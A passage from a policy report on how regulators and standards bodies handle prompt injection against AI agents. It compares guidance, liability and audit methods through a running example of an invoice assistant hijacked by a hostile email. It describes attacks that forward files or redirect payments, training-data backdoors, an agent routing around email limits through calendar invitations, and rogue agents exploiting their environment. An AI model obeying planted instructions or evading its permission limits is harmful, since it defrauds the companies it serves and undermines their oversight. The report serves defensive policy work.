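Attack (b), the false account number, is less certain to fail. The policy decision point would confirm that the assistant may make payments, but the agencies don't ask it to check where an account number came from. They want logs to record what information the agent retrieved, which would help an investigator afterwards. Their closest advice on prevention is to confirm "critical aspects" of an agent's output against multiple sources. Comparing the account number with the company's own records would stop the theft, but the company could also take the advice to mean having a second agent reread the same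 inbox, in which case the payment may well go through.

The agencies recommend using additional agents as checks. One should check new tasks against policy before they run, and several should agree before an action with moderate stakes. For high stakes, a person should also approve. But the agencies don't recommend keeping outside text away from a checking agent, which Anthropic and Google do. A company could therefore follow the agencies' advice and still show a hostile email to every agent that votes on whether to make a payment.

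#### No ranking of defences

The agencies advise against relying on any single mechanism, but they don't rank model-level defences against outside controls. That is somewhat surprising, because the UK's NCSC is one of the six agencies and its technical director had argued five months earlier for relying mainly on deterministic safeguards. The joint guidance comes closest to a ranking in its closing advice to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. This favours limiting damage but doesn't specify how to do it.

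Because the guidance doesn't rank these measures, companies can choose very different ones. One might adopt the instruction hierarchy, the filter and the checking agent, while another adopts the policy decision point and strict limits on access. Both could truthfully say they had followed much of the guidance, but a persuasive enough email could defeat all three of the first company's measures.

The exception to this flexibility is the agencies' advice that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive work. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), a national edition last modified in September, keeps this limit. Taken literally, the limit rules out an assistant that pays suppliers or opens confidential mail, which is much of what companies want agents for. It also seems to conflict with the agencies' own advice on approving high-stakes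 actions. The two are consistent if the agent only prepares such an action and a person carries it out, as in the third option under Meta's Rule of Two.

The agencies have a good reason for the limit. They consider reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible" because current testing methods are too sensitive to small changes and too far from real conditions. A company that can't measure how well its agent resists attack has some reason not to give it access to money.

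### NIST's work on agents

NIST has three projects that bear on agents and untrusted content. By December 2026, none of them appeared to have produced finished requirements.

The first is a set of questions. In January 2026, NIST's AI centre, CAISI, published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It names indirect prompt injection among the new risks that come with putting a model inside an agent. Respondents could comment on three groups of controls and on how mature each was:

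| Group | Examples that NIST gives |
|---|---|
| Model-level | Making the model more robust to prompt injection |
| Agent system-level | Prompt engineering, restrictions on data or tools, continuous monitoring |
| Human oversight | Approval of consequential actions, management of untrusted data, network access permissions |

These groups don't separate controls that still work after an attacker has persuaded the model from controls that don't. Prompt engineering is in the same row as tool restrictions, even though it only gives the model more text to read, while tool restrictions work whatever the model has read. Network permissions are listed under human oversight, although software can enforce them without anyone watching. If a later rule used these groups and required "system-level controls", a company might satisfy it with a carefully worded system prompt.

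The request is also narrow. It covers agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves and excludes chatbots and retrieval systems that don't act autonomously, unless they directly affect an agent's security. The EchoLeak attack got data out of Microsoft's Copilot, but the request would probably have excluded Copilot as used there, because it only retrieved documents and wrote an answer.

Comments closed on 9 March 2026. NIST committed itself only to saying that the replies may inform its evaluations and guidelines.

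#### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI launched the second project in February 2026, while the request for comments was still open. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the initiative has three parts: support for industry-led standards, support for open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST promises guidelines "in the months ahead". The announcement emphasizes adoption and US leadership as much as security, and it does not specifically address untrusted content.

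Work on agent identity has moved furthest. NIST took comments on a concept paper about agent identity and authorisation until 2 April. In October its staff published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second blog post in a series on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permission to act. The posts have no legal force, but identity matters for injection because a company can restrict an agent separately from its user only if other systems can tell the two apart.

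#### The control overlays

The third project could have the most practical effect. NIST keeps a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which US federal agencies have to apply to most of their systems. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. An overlay for agents could turn "least privilege" into specific controls that auditors know how to check.

NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) lists five planned volumes, on method, predictive AI, generative AI, controls for AI developers and, last, agents (NISTIR 8605D). NIST planned to release drafts through 2026 and 2027 and finish the series in 2027. In August 2026, NIST still listed single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases, and it seems not to have published a draft for either since.

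The overlays will also be voluntary, and NIST tells organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them. An agency or a large customer could still write an overlay into its contracts, which is how voluntary standards often become binding on suppliers.

### The October practices on rogue agents

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general. A recent executive order told federal agencies to use the term in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. CAISI now seems to be called CAISSI.

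The ten practices are voluntary. They mainly address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers. The joint guidance was published five months before this document, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* nevertheless calls the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of agents.

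Much of the technical advice would limit a hijacked agent as well as a rogue one. The agencies recommend least privilege, a strict list of permitted network destinations, a monitored gateway for the remaining traffic, and a way to stop an agent quickly. They want organisations to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit" weaknesses in their surroundings. This is a harsher assumption than the usual threat model for injection, in which the model can be tricked but does not itself try to defeat the software around it. Network rules that can contain an agent searching for a way out should also contain one that is following instructions in a stranger's email.

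#### Why an injection does not count

The document's central term is "control incident", which means that an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. According to a footnote, actions resulting from a prompt injection are therefore instructed, so the agencies don't treat them as the primary cause of a control incident.

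If the invoice assistant obeys the hostile email and forwards the files, the company therefore has no control incident to report. It does have a cybersecurity incident under the older federal definition, which covers any unauthorised threat to the confidentiality of information. The payment to the thief probably qualifies too, since that definition includes violations of law. The agencies wanted to separate an agent that goes wrong by itself from one that somebody attacks, because the two need different fixes.

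The distinction is hard to apply because an investigator has to find the planted text before calling an action instructed. If the investigator misses it, an attack will look like the work of a rogue agent. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop in May thought ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and logins may not capture prompt injection.

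False claims raise a different problem, because the manager directed the payment and the attacker only supplied a wrong fact. An "adversarial source" directed that payment only under a broad reading of "directed", and the footnote mentions just injections and models with deliberate backdoors.

In December, Parnes (2026), co-founder of a security company, argued in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the document leaves victims "dangerously exposed". His company has an interest in the matter, but the criticism fits the document's audience, since most victims of a hijacked agent neither train nor evaluate one.

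#### Reporting

At the reporting stage, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, organisations should meet their existing legal duties, including any duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA. They should also voluntarily share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST's centre and the NSA and, where appropriate, tell the public as early as feasible. The practices create no new duty to report. Injected actions fall outside the definition of a control incident, so the new voluntary channel may collect little information about them.

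NIST plans further guidance that could fill this gap. It will update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, which would naturally include injection, and a possible second part would cover misuse and malfunction. NIST also plans to look at what companies should log. Participants in the May workshop wanted records of an agent's reasoning as well as its network traffic. They also warned that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that holds credentials for several connected services, so responders may have to revoke those credentials first.

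### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which is binding and backed by penalties, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, their security measures must address inputs designed to make a model err, poisoned training data and some other attacks specific to AI.

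The article doesn't mention prompt injection, but its terms seem broad enough to cover it. In the NCSC's example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV. The applicant has no say over how the recruiter's system scores the CV, and a hidden line that changes the score alters the system's output by exploiting a weakness in how it reads text. The same reasoning should cover a false statement of fact, as long as the applicant meant it to cause the model to make a mistake.

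The article applies only to "high-risk" systems, which excludes most office agents. The Act's high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, education, credit scoring of individuals and critical infrastructure, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. It includes a recruiter's agent that ranks candidates but not an assistant that pays a company's suppliers, even though that assistant can lose a great deal of money.

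The duties for the listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the duties will now apply from 2 August 2028. The European Commission proposed the delay largely because the technical standards that would spell out the duties were late.

Until those standards exist, the article leaves open whether a defence should be in the model or outside it. It requires "technical solutions" appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. A provider (the Act's word for the company that places a system on the market) could argue that a well-trained model is enough. A regulator would have good grounds to disagree, at least for an agent whose mistakes could cause serious harm, because adaptive attackers have often broken defences that rely on training and filters. But the regulator would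 have to argue from the word "appropriate", with no specific rule to cite.

Other articles add duties for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires human oversight and warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. Article 73 generally gives providers up to 15 days to report a serious incident, with shorter deadlines for the most serious cases. Serious incidents include death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and disruption of critical infrastructure, but many successful injections would cause none of these.

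The General Data Protection Regulation already applies to ordinary office agents in the EU. It requires organisations to protect personal data with security measures appropriate to the risk. If the forwarded files contain staff records, the company may have broken this duty whether or not its assistant counts as high-risk. The regulation is much less relevant to the payment to the thief, which need not expose anyone's personal data.

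#### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which most agents run on. Developers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must evaluate and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model itself. The voluntary code of practice of July 2025 sets out a way to show compliance, but the duties apply whether or not a developer signs it.

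The code's security commitments are mostly about preventing the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Its safety commitments are more relevant to hostile content. Signatories must adopt mitigations that stay robust under adversarial pressure, and the code's examples include training a model to refuse certain requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. The code also mentions techniques for safe "ecosystems" of agents, such as ways to identify the model behind an agent.

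These commitments are meant to prevent large-scale harm. Every signatory must assess the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer could fully comply with the code even if its model sent a supplier's payment to the wrong account. Signatories must report serious incidents involving the model within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, but a single deployer's loss would rarely be serious enough to qualify.

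### Singapore, ETSI and OWASP

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy agents, whether they built or bought them. Under the framework, these organisations should assess and limit risks before deployment, keep people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place and help users act responsibly.

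The first step in the Singapore framework matters most for untrusted content. An organisation should judge a planned use by what data the agent can reach, whether it has access to outside systems, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether anyone can undo its actions. It should then limit the agent's tools and permissions to match. These criteria resemble Meta's Rule of Two, but the framework sets no fixed limit on how many of these properties an agent may combine. The framework also calls for human approval at significant points, such as before irreversible actions, and warns that approvers can become careless.

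ETSI has turned TS 104 223, the specification David C tied his advice to, into a full European Standard, EN 304 223, which is on the six agencies' reading list. The standard names indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software, and it sets requirements for developers and "system operators", roughly the deployers. Both must design systems to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs. When an AI system connects to other systems or data sources, they must give it only the permissions it needs to function and assess the risk of each permission.

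This permissions rule is narrower than the joint guidance but firmer. The standard uses "shall" where the six agencies recommend, and an auditor can check compliance by comparing a list of permissions with a list of functions. The rule covers only what the agent is allowed to access, so it does not protect against a false account number. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

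The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation whose lists of common software flaws many security teams use, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026. The first entry is "agent goal hijack", which includes indirect prompt injection. Other entries cover misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privileges, poisoned memory and people's misplaced trust in agents. Several of these problems remain even when an agent uses only its permitted tools.

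OWASP also makes the clearest case for outside enforcement. It advises developers to treat the model's output as untrusted and to check the intent and arguments of each tool call against policy before it runs. Checking the arguments could catch the false account number if the company writes a rule for it. The list has no legal force, and OWASP does not certify products against it.

### State frontier-AI laws in the US

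California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, barely address this problem. They apply to developers of the most powerful models, place the heaviest duties on the largest companies, and concern catastrophic risk. California's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must publish how they manage such risks and report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. A hijacked agent could in principle cause harm on that scale, for example by carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision, so a developer's published framework might have to cover prompt injection. Neither law requires a check on an agent's actions or imposes any duty on a company that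 connects an assistant to its bank account.

### The texts compared

The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Text | Untrusted content | Addressed to | Binding? | Enforcement outside the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance of six agencies | Names indirect prompt injection; recommends an instruction hierarchy, filters and checks on tool results | Those who develop, sell or operate agents | No | Yes, as one layer among many, with a policy decision on each request |
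| CAISI's request for information | Names indirect prompt injection as a risk | Anyone with relevant expertise | No; closed in March 2026 | Asks about it |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | Nothing specific in the announcement | Industry and standards bodies | No; guidelines still to come | Not yet |
| NIST overlays for agents | No public draft found | Organisations that use agents | No; completion planned for 2027 | Not known |
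| October practices on rogue agents | Injected actions count as "instructed" and fall outside the main definition | Mainly those who train or evaluate highly capable agents | No | Yes, through least privilege, permitted destinations and a monitored gateway |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Not by name; covers inputs designed to make a model err | Providers of high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Leaves the choice to the provider |
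| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Asks for mitigations that withstand adversarial pressure, aimed at large-scale harm | Developers of general-purpose models; the safety chapter covers only the most capable | Voluntary, but the duties behind it bind | No requirement to check an agent's actions |
| Singapore's framework | Treats access to outside systems as a source of risk | Organisations that deploy agents | No | Yes, through limits on tools and permissions |
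| ETSI EN 304 223 | Names indirect prompt injection; systems must withstand adversarial attacks | Developers and system operators | Only if a law or contract requires it | In part, through minimum permissions |
| OWASP's list for agentic applications | Puts goal hijack first | Developers and security teams | No | Yes, with a check before each tool call |
| California and New York frontier laws | Not addressed | Developers of the most powerful models | Yes; New York's from January 2027 | No |

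## Who should carry the duty

Where a defence sits determines who has to build it. Only the developer of a closed model can change its training, and only whoever writes the runtime can make it check where an account number came from. A law requiring models to resist hostile content would therefore bind a few large developers, while a law requiring least privilege, which limits an agent to the access its task needs, would bind every office that connects an assistant to its inbox.

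At least five parties have some control over the invoice assistant, though one company may fill several of these roles.

| Party | Can see | Can change | Cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its own test results, and traffic to models it hosts | The model's training | Which account a given supplier really uses |
| Maker of the agent software | Every route from an email to a tool call | The runtime, its checks and its default permissions | Whether a customer's records are correct |
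| Deployer | Its own suppliers, staff and files | Which accounts it connects, spending limits and approvals | How a closed model or runtime will handle a new attack |
| Provider of tools or hosting | The requests that reach its service | What each function does and which credentials it accepts | Why the agent made a request |
| User | The request and the final answer | The wording of the task, and any approval | What the agent read along the way |

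Several parties each hold part of the information needed to stop attack (b), the false account number. The runtime can record that the number came from an outside sender, the company can see that it differs from the one on file, and the banks know whose account it is. British banks already compare a payee's name with the name on the account, which would help if the assistant's payment tool stopped at a mismatch. The model developer has none of this information, but it is better placed to defend against attack (a), because an order to forward confidential files looks much the same at every company.

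Cost is another reason to place some duties high up the chain. If a software maker can add a safeguard once for C, and each of its n customers would otherwise spend c on a substitute, the maker should do it whenever

C < n × c

Suppose a rule that holds payments to unregistered accounts costs the maker £200,000, and a workaround costs each of 10,000 customers £500. Together, the customers would spend £5 million. They would still have to keep their own supplier lists up to date, because nobody else can.

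### The Frontier Model Forum's division

The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026) gives the most explicit division of labour. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, which is an industry body. The brief describes agent security as a shared responsibility. Model developers should anticipate how people will use their models, help others add safeguards and continue their work on prompt injection. Deployers can use sandboxes, least privilege, monitoring, checks on inputs and outputs and, where appropriate, audit logs. Users decide how much to entrust to the agent.

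Anthropic, a model developer, had already proposed much the same split in its March reply to the US request for information (Anthropic, 2026). It wrote that developers "have work to do on robustness" and that deployers have established practices to draw on. Its list of those practices is nearly identical to the Forum's.

The division shifts some of the burden onto deployers, because their tasks are much easier to check. After a theft, an investigator can establish whether a company used a sandbox. But there is no agreement on how much resistance to injection is enough, so a developer can always say it is still working on the problem. The Forum also gives no task to the makers of agent software, even though its founding members make some of the most widely used agent software. Yet it calls the harness, its word for most of the runtime, "a natural control point for monitoring, verification,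 logging, and enforcement".

There is still a good case for much of the division, because training can't guarantee that a model will resist hostile content, and only the deployer knows what its agent needs to access. The Forum adds that guidance should match the layers each party directly controls, so a company would not have to secure a runtime it cannot configure. Some members already build these controls into their products, as Anthropic did with the Cowork virtual machine. The division therefore works fairly well when a company writes its own agent on top of a developer's model, but badly when the company buys a finished agent, unless the seller accepts the duties that come with the runtime.

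### Replies to the US request

NIST's request for information drew more than 80 substantive replies, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), an overview from the Technology Policy Institute. Respondents most often said that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than build a new one. Several, including the Forum, wanted at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), the official account, reports wide agreement that security concerns are holding back adoption, along with requests for implementation guidance, information-sharing and standards. Respondents broadly agreed on the controls, but that does not settle who should install them.

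Perplexity's position would require a good deal of companies that, like Perplexity, run agents for their own customers. Of the layers that Li and colleagues recommend in the company's reply, only the trained model has to come from a model developer. A company that runs agents can itself build the filters, the monitoring and the final check in ordinary code.

Banks, which deploy agents in a heavily regulated industry, asked for help more than for new duties. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use* (2026) reports that the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute wanted voluntary guidance that favours no particular technology. In its *Letter to NIST Concerning AI Agents* (2026), the Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), which represents smaller banks, asked for a "Know Your Agent" approach that would let a bank identify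 which agent is acting, what it may do and who approved that authority. ICBA also wanted "constrained deployments by default" in high-risk settings, which would put the first duty for a bought agent on the seller, who chooses the defaults.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, moved furthest from the Forum's approach. Mallah (2026) argues in *NIST RFI Response* that companies will adopt security practices once they know they can be sued for failures, and that developers, deployers and users should all be liable. He also wants large companies that sell access to models to register customers who run autonomous agents and to set rules for suspending those whose agents swarm. Developers can do this only for models they host. Making all three parties liable gives each a reason to take care, but it doesn't settle who should have stopped a particular hostile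 email, and each could blame another.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration's agenda, proposes separate standards for developers and deployers in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (Mahmood, 2026). The standards for developers mainly address poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. Congress could make minimum standards binding on all large developers. For hijacked agents, Mahmood relies mostly on controls that deployers install under voluntary guidance, with open-source tools for institutions that can't build their own. He treats research into more robust models as a public good that companies underfund, and suggests federal funding of tens of millions of dollars a year. That is a fair argument for subsidy, but the proposal leaves developers with no firm duty to make their models resist injection.

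### An open-weight model in home-made software

Suppose an engineer at the office manager's company downloads an open-weight model, whose trained weights anyone can copy and run, and writes a short program that connects it to the inbox and the payment service. The company is now the software maker, the deployer and the host. The model's developer cannot see the emails, add a filter or recall the copy. If the engineer fine-tunes the model on old invoices, its resistance to injection may change, and the developer's published results no longer describe it.

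When a company does the work a vendor would otherwise have done, nearly all the duty has to fall on that company, because nobody else can act. This is demanding for a small business, but the company chose to take on the work. A law would cover such a company if it applied to anyone who connects an agent to money or private data, but not if it applied only to sellers of agents.

The developer should still be responsible for what it did before release. It should publish how the model performed under attack, because a company using the model won't learn this from ordinary use. A model that falls for nearly every attack might still process legitimate invoices perfectly well. The developer should also protect its training data. Mahmood cites an experiment in which as few as 250 malicious documents planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, in models with 13 billion parameters.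 A company that downloaded such a model would have little chance of finding the trigger.

### A small firm with a hosted agent

Now suppose the company subscribes to a finished assistant that runs on a vendor's servers. The company can choose which mailbox and bank account to connect, but it can't see whether the software records where an account number came from, or whether a model meant to check payments reads the same hostile email as the agent.

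The Forum and the EU AI Act use the word "deployer" differently. The Forum uses it for those who serve an agent to users, so the vendor is the deployer and the company is a user. Under the Act, a company that uses an AI system in its work is the deployer, and the vendor would normally be the provider. Someone who applied the Act's definition to the Forum's list would wrongly conclude that the company had to sandbox software whose internals it cannot access.

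Some of the available help doesn't fit this case either. The company can't install Mahmood's open-source monitoring tools inside somebody else's runtime. ACT, a trade association for app developers, warned NIST not to write guidance that only companies with vast computing resources could follow. Wallsten and Oh Lam found no other reply that directly raised this threat to smaller competitors. Safe defaults would help the manager's company more. If the assistant can't pay a new account until someone turns that ability on, a business with no security staff is protected from the start.

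The vendor should be responsible for the runtime, its default permissions and the tools it supplies. The company using the assistant should be responsible for what it connects to the assistant and for the limits it can set at its bank. If the vendor won't explain how the assistant handles account numbers, the company can let the assistant prepare payments and have a person release them.

### What each party should tell the next

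A deployer can't set sensible limits on an agent without knowing where it is weak. Anthropic told NIST that deployers in regulated sectors have no standard way to evaluate threats such as prompt injection for their own uses, and so cannot make informed decisions about accepting the risk. Even before a standard evaluation exists, each party could share what it already knows about the agent's weaknesses.

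| From | To | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Software maker | Attack success rates, with the tools, settings and number of attempts; whether the attackers adapted; the kinds of attack that still work |
| Software maker | Deployer | Default permissions; which checks are ordinary code and which are models; what outside text those models read |
| Provider of tools or hosting | Software maker and deployer | What each function can read, change or send; who can write to the content it returns; notice of changes |
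| Deployer | User | Which actions run without approval; which sources the agent trusts; how to stop it |

Mallah proposes a mandatory "AI bill of materials", a list of an agent's model, software, tools and other components, with their origins, versions and known vulnerabilities. It would show the manager's company that the vendor had changed the model since its last security test. But a list of components doesn't show everything they can do. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent without email access finds that it can send a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. A bill of materials would list the calendar, but the company would also need to know that outsiders can read what the agent writes there.

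Vendors who object that publishing weaknesses helps attackers can describe the kind of attack without releasing working attack text, and share the details only with customers. Secrecy offers limited protection anyway when an attacker can buy the same product and experiment on it.

Developers also need information from deployers, since they can't train a model against an attack that nobody reports. Mallah wants incident reports to be mandatory for deployments above a certain size, because organisations have reasons to keep failures quiet. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions asked for durable logs that distinguish what a person intended from what an agent did. If the agent pays the thief, such a log should show that the manager asked to pay the supplier and that the account number came from an email. Without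 the log, the company and the vendor would have little evidence of whose control failed.

### Shared infrastructure

Some safeguards need systems that no single vendor can supply. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared technical systems and protocols outside the agents. These would link an agent's actions to the people or organisations responsible, shape its dealings with others, and help detect and undo harm. With such a system, a bank could tell that a payment request came from a company's AI assistant rather than from a manager, and apply a lower limit.

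Mallah wants a similar credential, one that nobody can forge and that shows an agent's identity, the model it runs on, who controls it and what it may do. He is less hopeful about undoing harm, because nobody can recall a sent email or a settled payment. Identity checks also do little against the false account number, since the request comes from the real assistant using its own authority.

Someone also has to choose the design of a shared system. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that if NIST adopts one company's approach to agent identity, every other company will have to build around it, and the chosen company will gain a lasting advantage. They make the same point about any mandatory enforcement layer. Requiring a result, such as the ability to revoke an agent's access without locking out its user, would leave more room for competing designs.

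### Who bears the loss now

Mallah argues that existing US laws on consumer protection, computer fraud, and negligence and other civil wrongs already make developers and deployers liable when their systems cause harm, and he wants the authorities to confirm this. He also points to an Ohio bill, still under consideration when he wrote in March 2026, that would deny AI systems legal personhood. The bill would place liability on developers, manufacturers and owners, and stop companies from using underfunded subsidiaries to avoid it.

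In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), one of the best-known rulings on a company's AI system, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling supports holding deployers responsible for what their systems tell customers. The case involved no attacker, and the tribunal did not decide what happens when a stranger has planted the false statement, or whether the deployer could recover the money from a vendor.

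The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets individuals claim for injury, damage to personal property and loss of personal data. The manager's company could not use the directive to recover a stolen payment, because only individuals can claim and the loss is purely financial. The directive exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside a commercial activity, so even an injured person may have no claim against the developers of some open models.

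The company therefore has to rely mostly on its contract. Software vendors commonly cap their liability at the fees a customer paid over the previous year. If the assistant costs £2,400 a year and a thief takes £35,000, the company would lose at least £32,600 under such a cap, even if the vendor's software was at fault. A large bank can negotiate better terms, but a small firm usually has to accept the standard ones.

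Voluntary guidance could change this without any new law. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to treat a published NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, and expect insurers and government buyers to adopt it too. A company that let its assistant pay any account might then struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care.

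## What a requirement could say and how to test compliance

A court, an insurer or a customer can hold a company to a standard only if somebody can check whether the company met it. "Take reasonable steps against prompt injection" is too vague for that. A more precise requirement could specify a result, such as an attack success rate below 1% in a specified test. It could specify a design, such as making every payment pass a check that the text of an email cannot rewrite. Or it could specify a process, such as assessing risks, documenting decisions and reviewing them.

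### Results, designs and processes

| Kind of rule | How an auditor verifies it | How it ages | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Attacks the agent and counts successes | The limit can stay, but someone has to keep renewing the attacks | Use easy attacks, repeat the test until the agent passes, or sell an agent that refuses most tasks |
| Design | Reads the code and sends forbidden actions straight to the check | New wording in attacks makes no difference, but new kinds of agent may not fit | Write rules so broad that they allow nearly everything, or leave one tool outside the check |
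| Process | Reads documents and interviews staff | Well, because it names no technique | Write good documents and change nothing |

The Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours lighter regulation, argues that well-written result rules are often more effective and efficient than design rules because they leave companies more freedom. Result rules work best when the result is easy to measure, but an agent's attack success rate depends heavily on who is attacking. Spotlighting could have passed a rule that limited attack success to 2% on a fixed set of attacks, yet adaptive attacks later defeated it almost every time. A result rule also needs to set a minimum for useful work, because otherwise an agent that does nothing would pass.

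An auditor can verify compliance with a design rule without persuading the model to misbehave. If the check is ordinary code, the auditor can submit a payment to an unregistered account, as though an attacker already controlled the model, and see whether the check blocks it. The rule must state what the check has to examine, because a simple list of permitted tools would satisfy a rule that required only "a check outside the model". In tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, such a list allowed 27 of 33 harmful calls.

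In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue for process rules, which would require each company to plan for its own risks, act on the plan, check the results and correct what went wrong, with outside audits where appropriate. They argue that AI systems vary too much and change too fast for a regulator to prescribe one design or one test, and that companies know more about their systems than the regulator does. A blunt rule can also fail to achieve its purpose. For example, if a law bans race as an input, a model may still discriminate through postcodes. They cite evidence that process rules reduced toxic air pollution and foodborne illness.

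This evidence applies only partly to attackers, who, unlike bacteria and chemical leaks, can study a company's safety plan and look for gaps in it. Process rules are also hard to enforce. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) notes that what counts as "good management" is ambiguous. A company could comply just by assessing the risk of a false account number and recording that it accepts the risk.

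Secure-software standards have the same weakness. NIST's resources for agent security include SP 800-218A, which adapts its general framework for secure software development to generative AI. In 2022 the US government told federal agencies to get their software suppliers to sign statements that they followed practices from the general framework. A signature makes somebody answerable for a false statement, but it doesn't show how the finished product behaves under attack.

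Coglianese and Crum accept that a regulator can add specific design rules where good practice is clear. Payments by an agent seem to be such a case, since a company usually knows which accounts its suppliers use.

### What happened with payment cards

Merchants that accept payment cards have worked under detailed security rules for about two decades. The card brands' standard, PCI DSS, has 12 main requirements, which cover topics including encryption, access, logging and testing. It mixes design and process rules, and banks enforce it by making merchants prove compliance to keep their accounts.

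Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested companies that certify the payment card security of online shops. They built a shop with 35 flaws that they could switch on and off, and paid six companies to scan it. All six certified versions that still had major flaws. None of the approved scanners detected SQL injection, and some issued a certificate even after finding a flaw that should have meant automatic failure. The team then scanned 1,203 real shops and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. The work dates from 2019, and the scanners may have improved since.

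A merchant chooses and pays its scanner, so a strict scanner may lose customers to a lenient one. A regulator for agents could guard against this by copying the team's method, keeping a demonstration agent with known vulnerabilities, such as a second payment tool that bypasses the check, and licensing only the auditors who find them.

Companies that pass an audit also let their controls lapse. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* found that in 2023 only 14.3% of organisations had every required control in place at an interim assessment, some months before the annual one. Nearly all had passed an earlier assessment. Most were probably close, because on average just 4.5% of controls were missing. Regular security testing was the weakest area, with 47.6% of organisations fully compliant, compared with 60.3% for logging. Verizon sells these assessments, and it attributes part of the decline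 to the move to a new version of the standard. Judging by the percentages, the sample was probably only about 63 organisations.

The rules may still protect companies that really follow them. Verizon investigated nearly 300 card breaches between 2010 and 2016, and none of the victims was fully compliant at the time, according to its *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017). This figure probably overstates the benefit, because an investigator who knows that a breach happened will search harder for a failed control than a routine auditor would. It is consistent with Rahaman and colleagues' finding that certified companies can be far from compliant. They note that the retailer Target was officially compliant when it leaked data on 40 million cards in 2013.

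### How many attempts a test needs

Suppose an auditor attacks an agent n times and never succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero, and medical researchers have a standard way to calculate how far above when a trial finds no side effects. If each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and no attempt affects another, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

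(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact formula, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut for samples above 30, 3/n, known as the rule of three. Solving for n gives the sample size an auditor needs.

| Rate the auditor wants to rule out | Attempts needed if none succeeds | Attempts needed if one succeeds | Expected successes at that rate in 10,000 hostile messages |
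|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 | About 470 | 100 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,700 | 10 |
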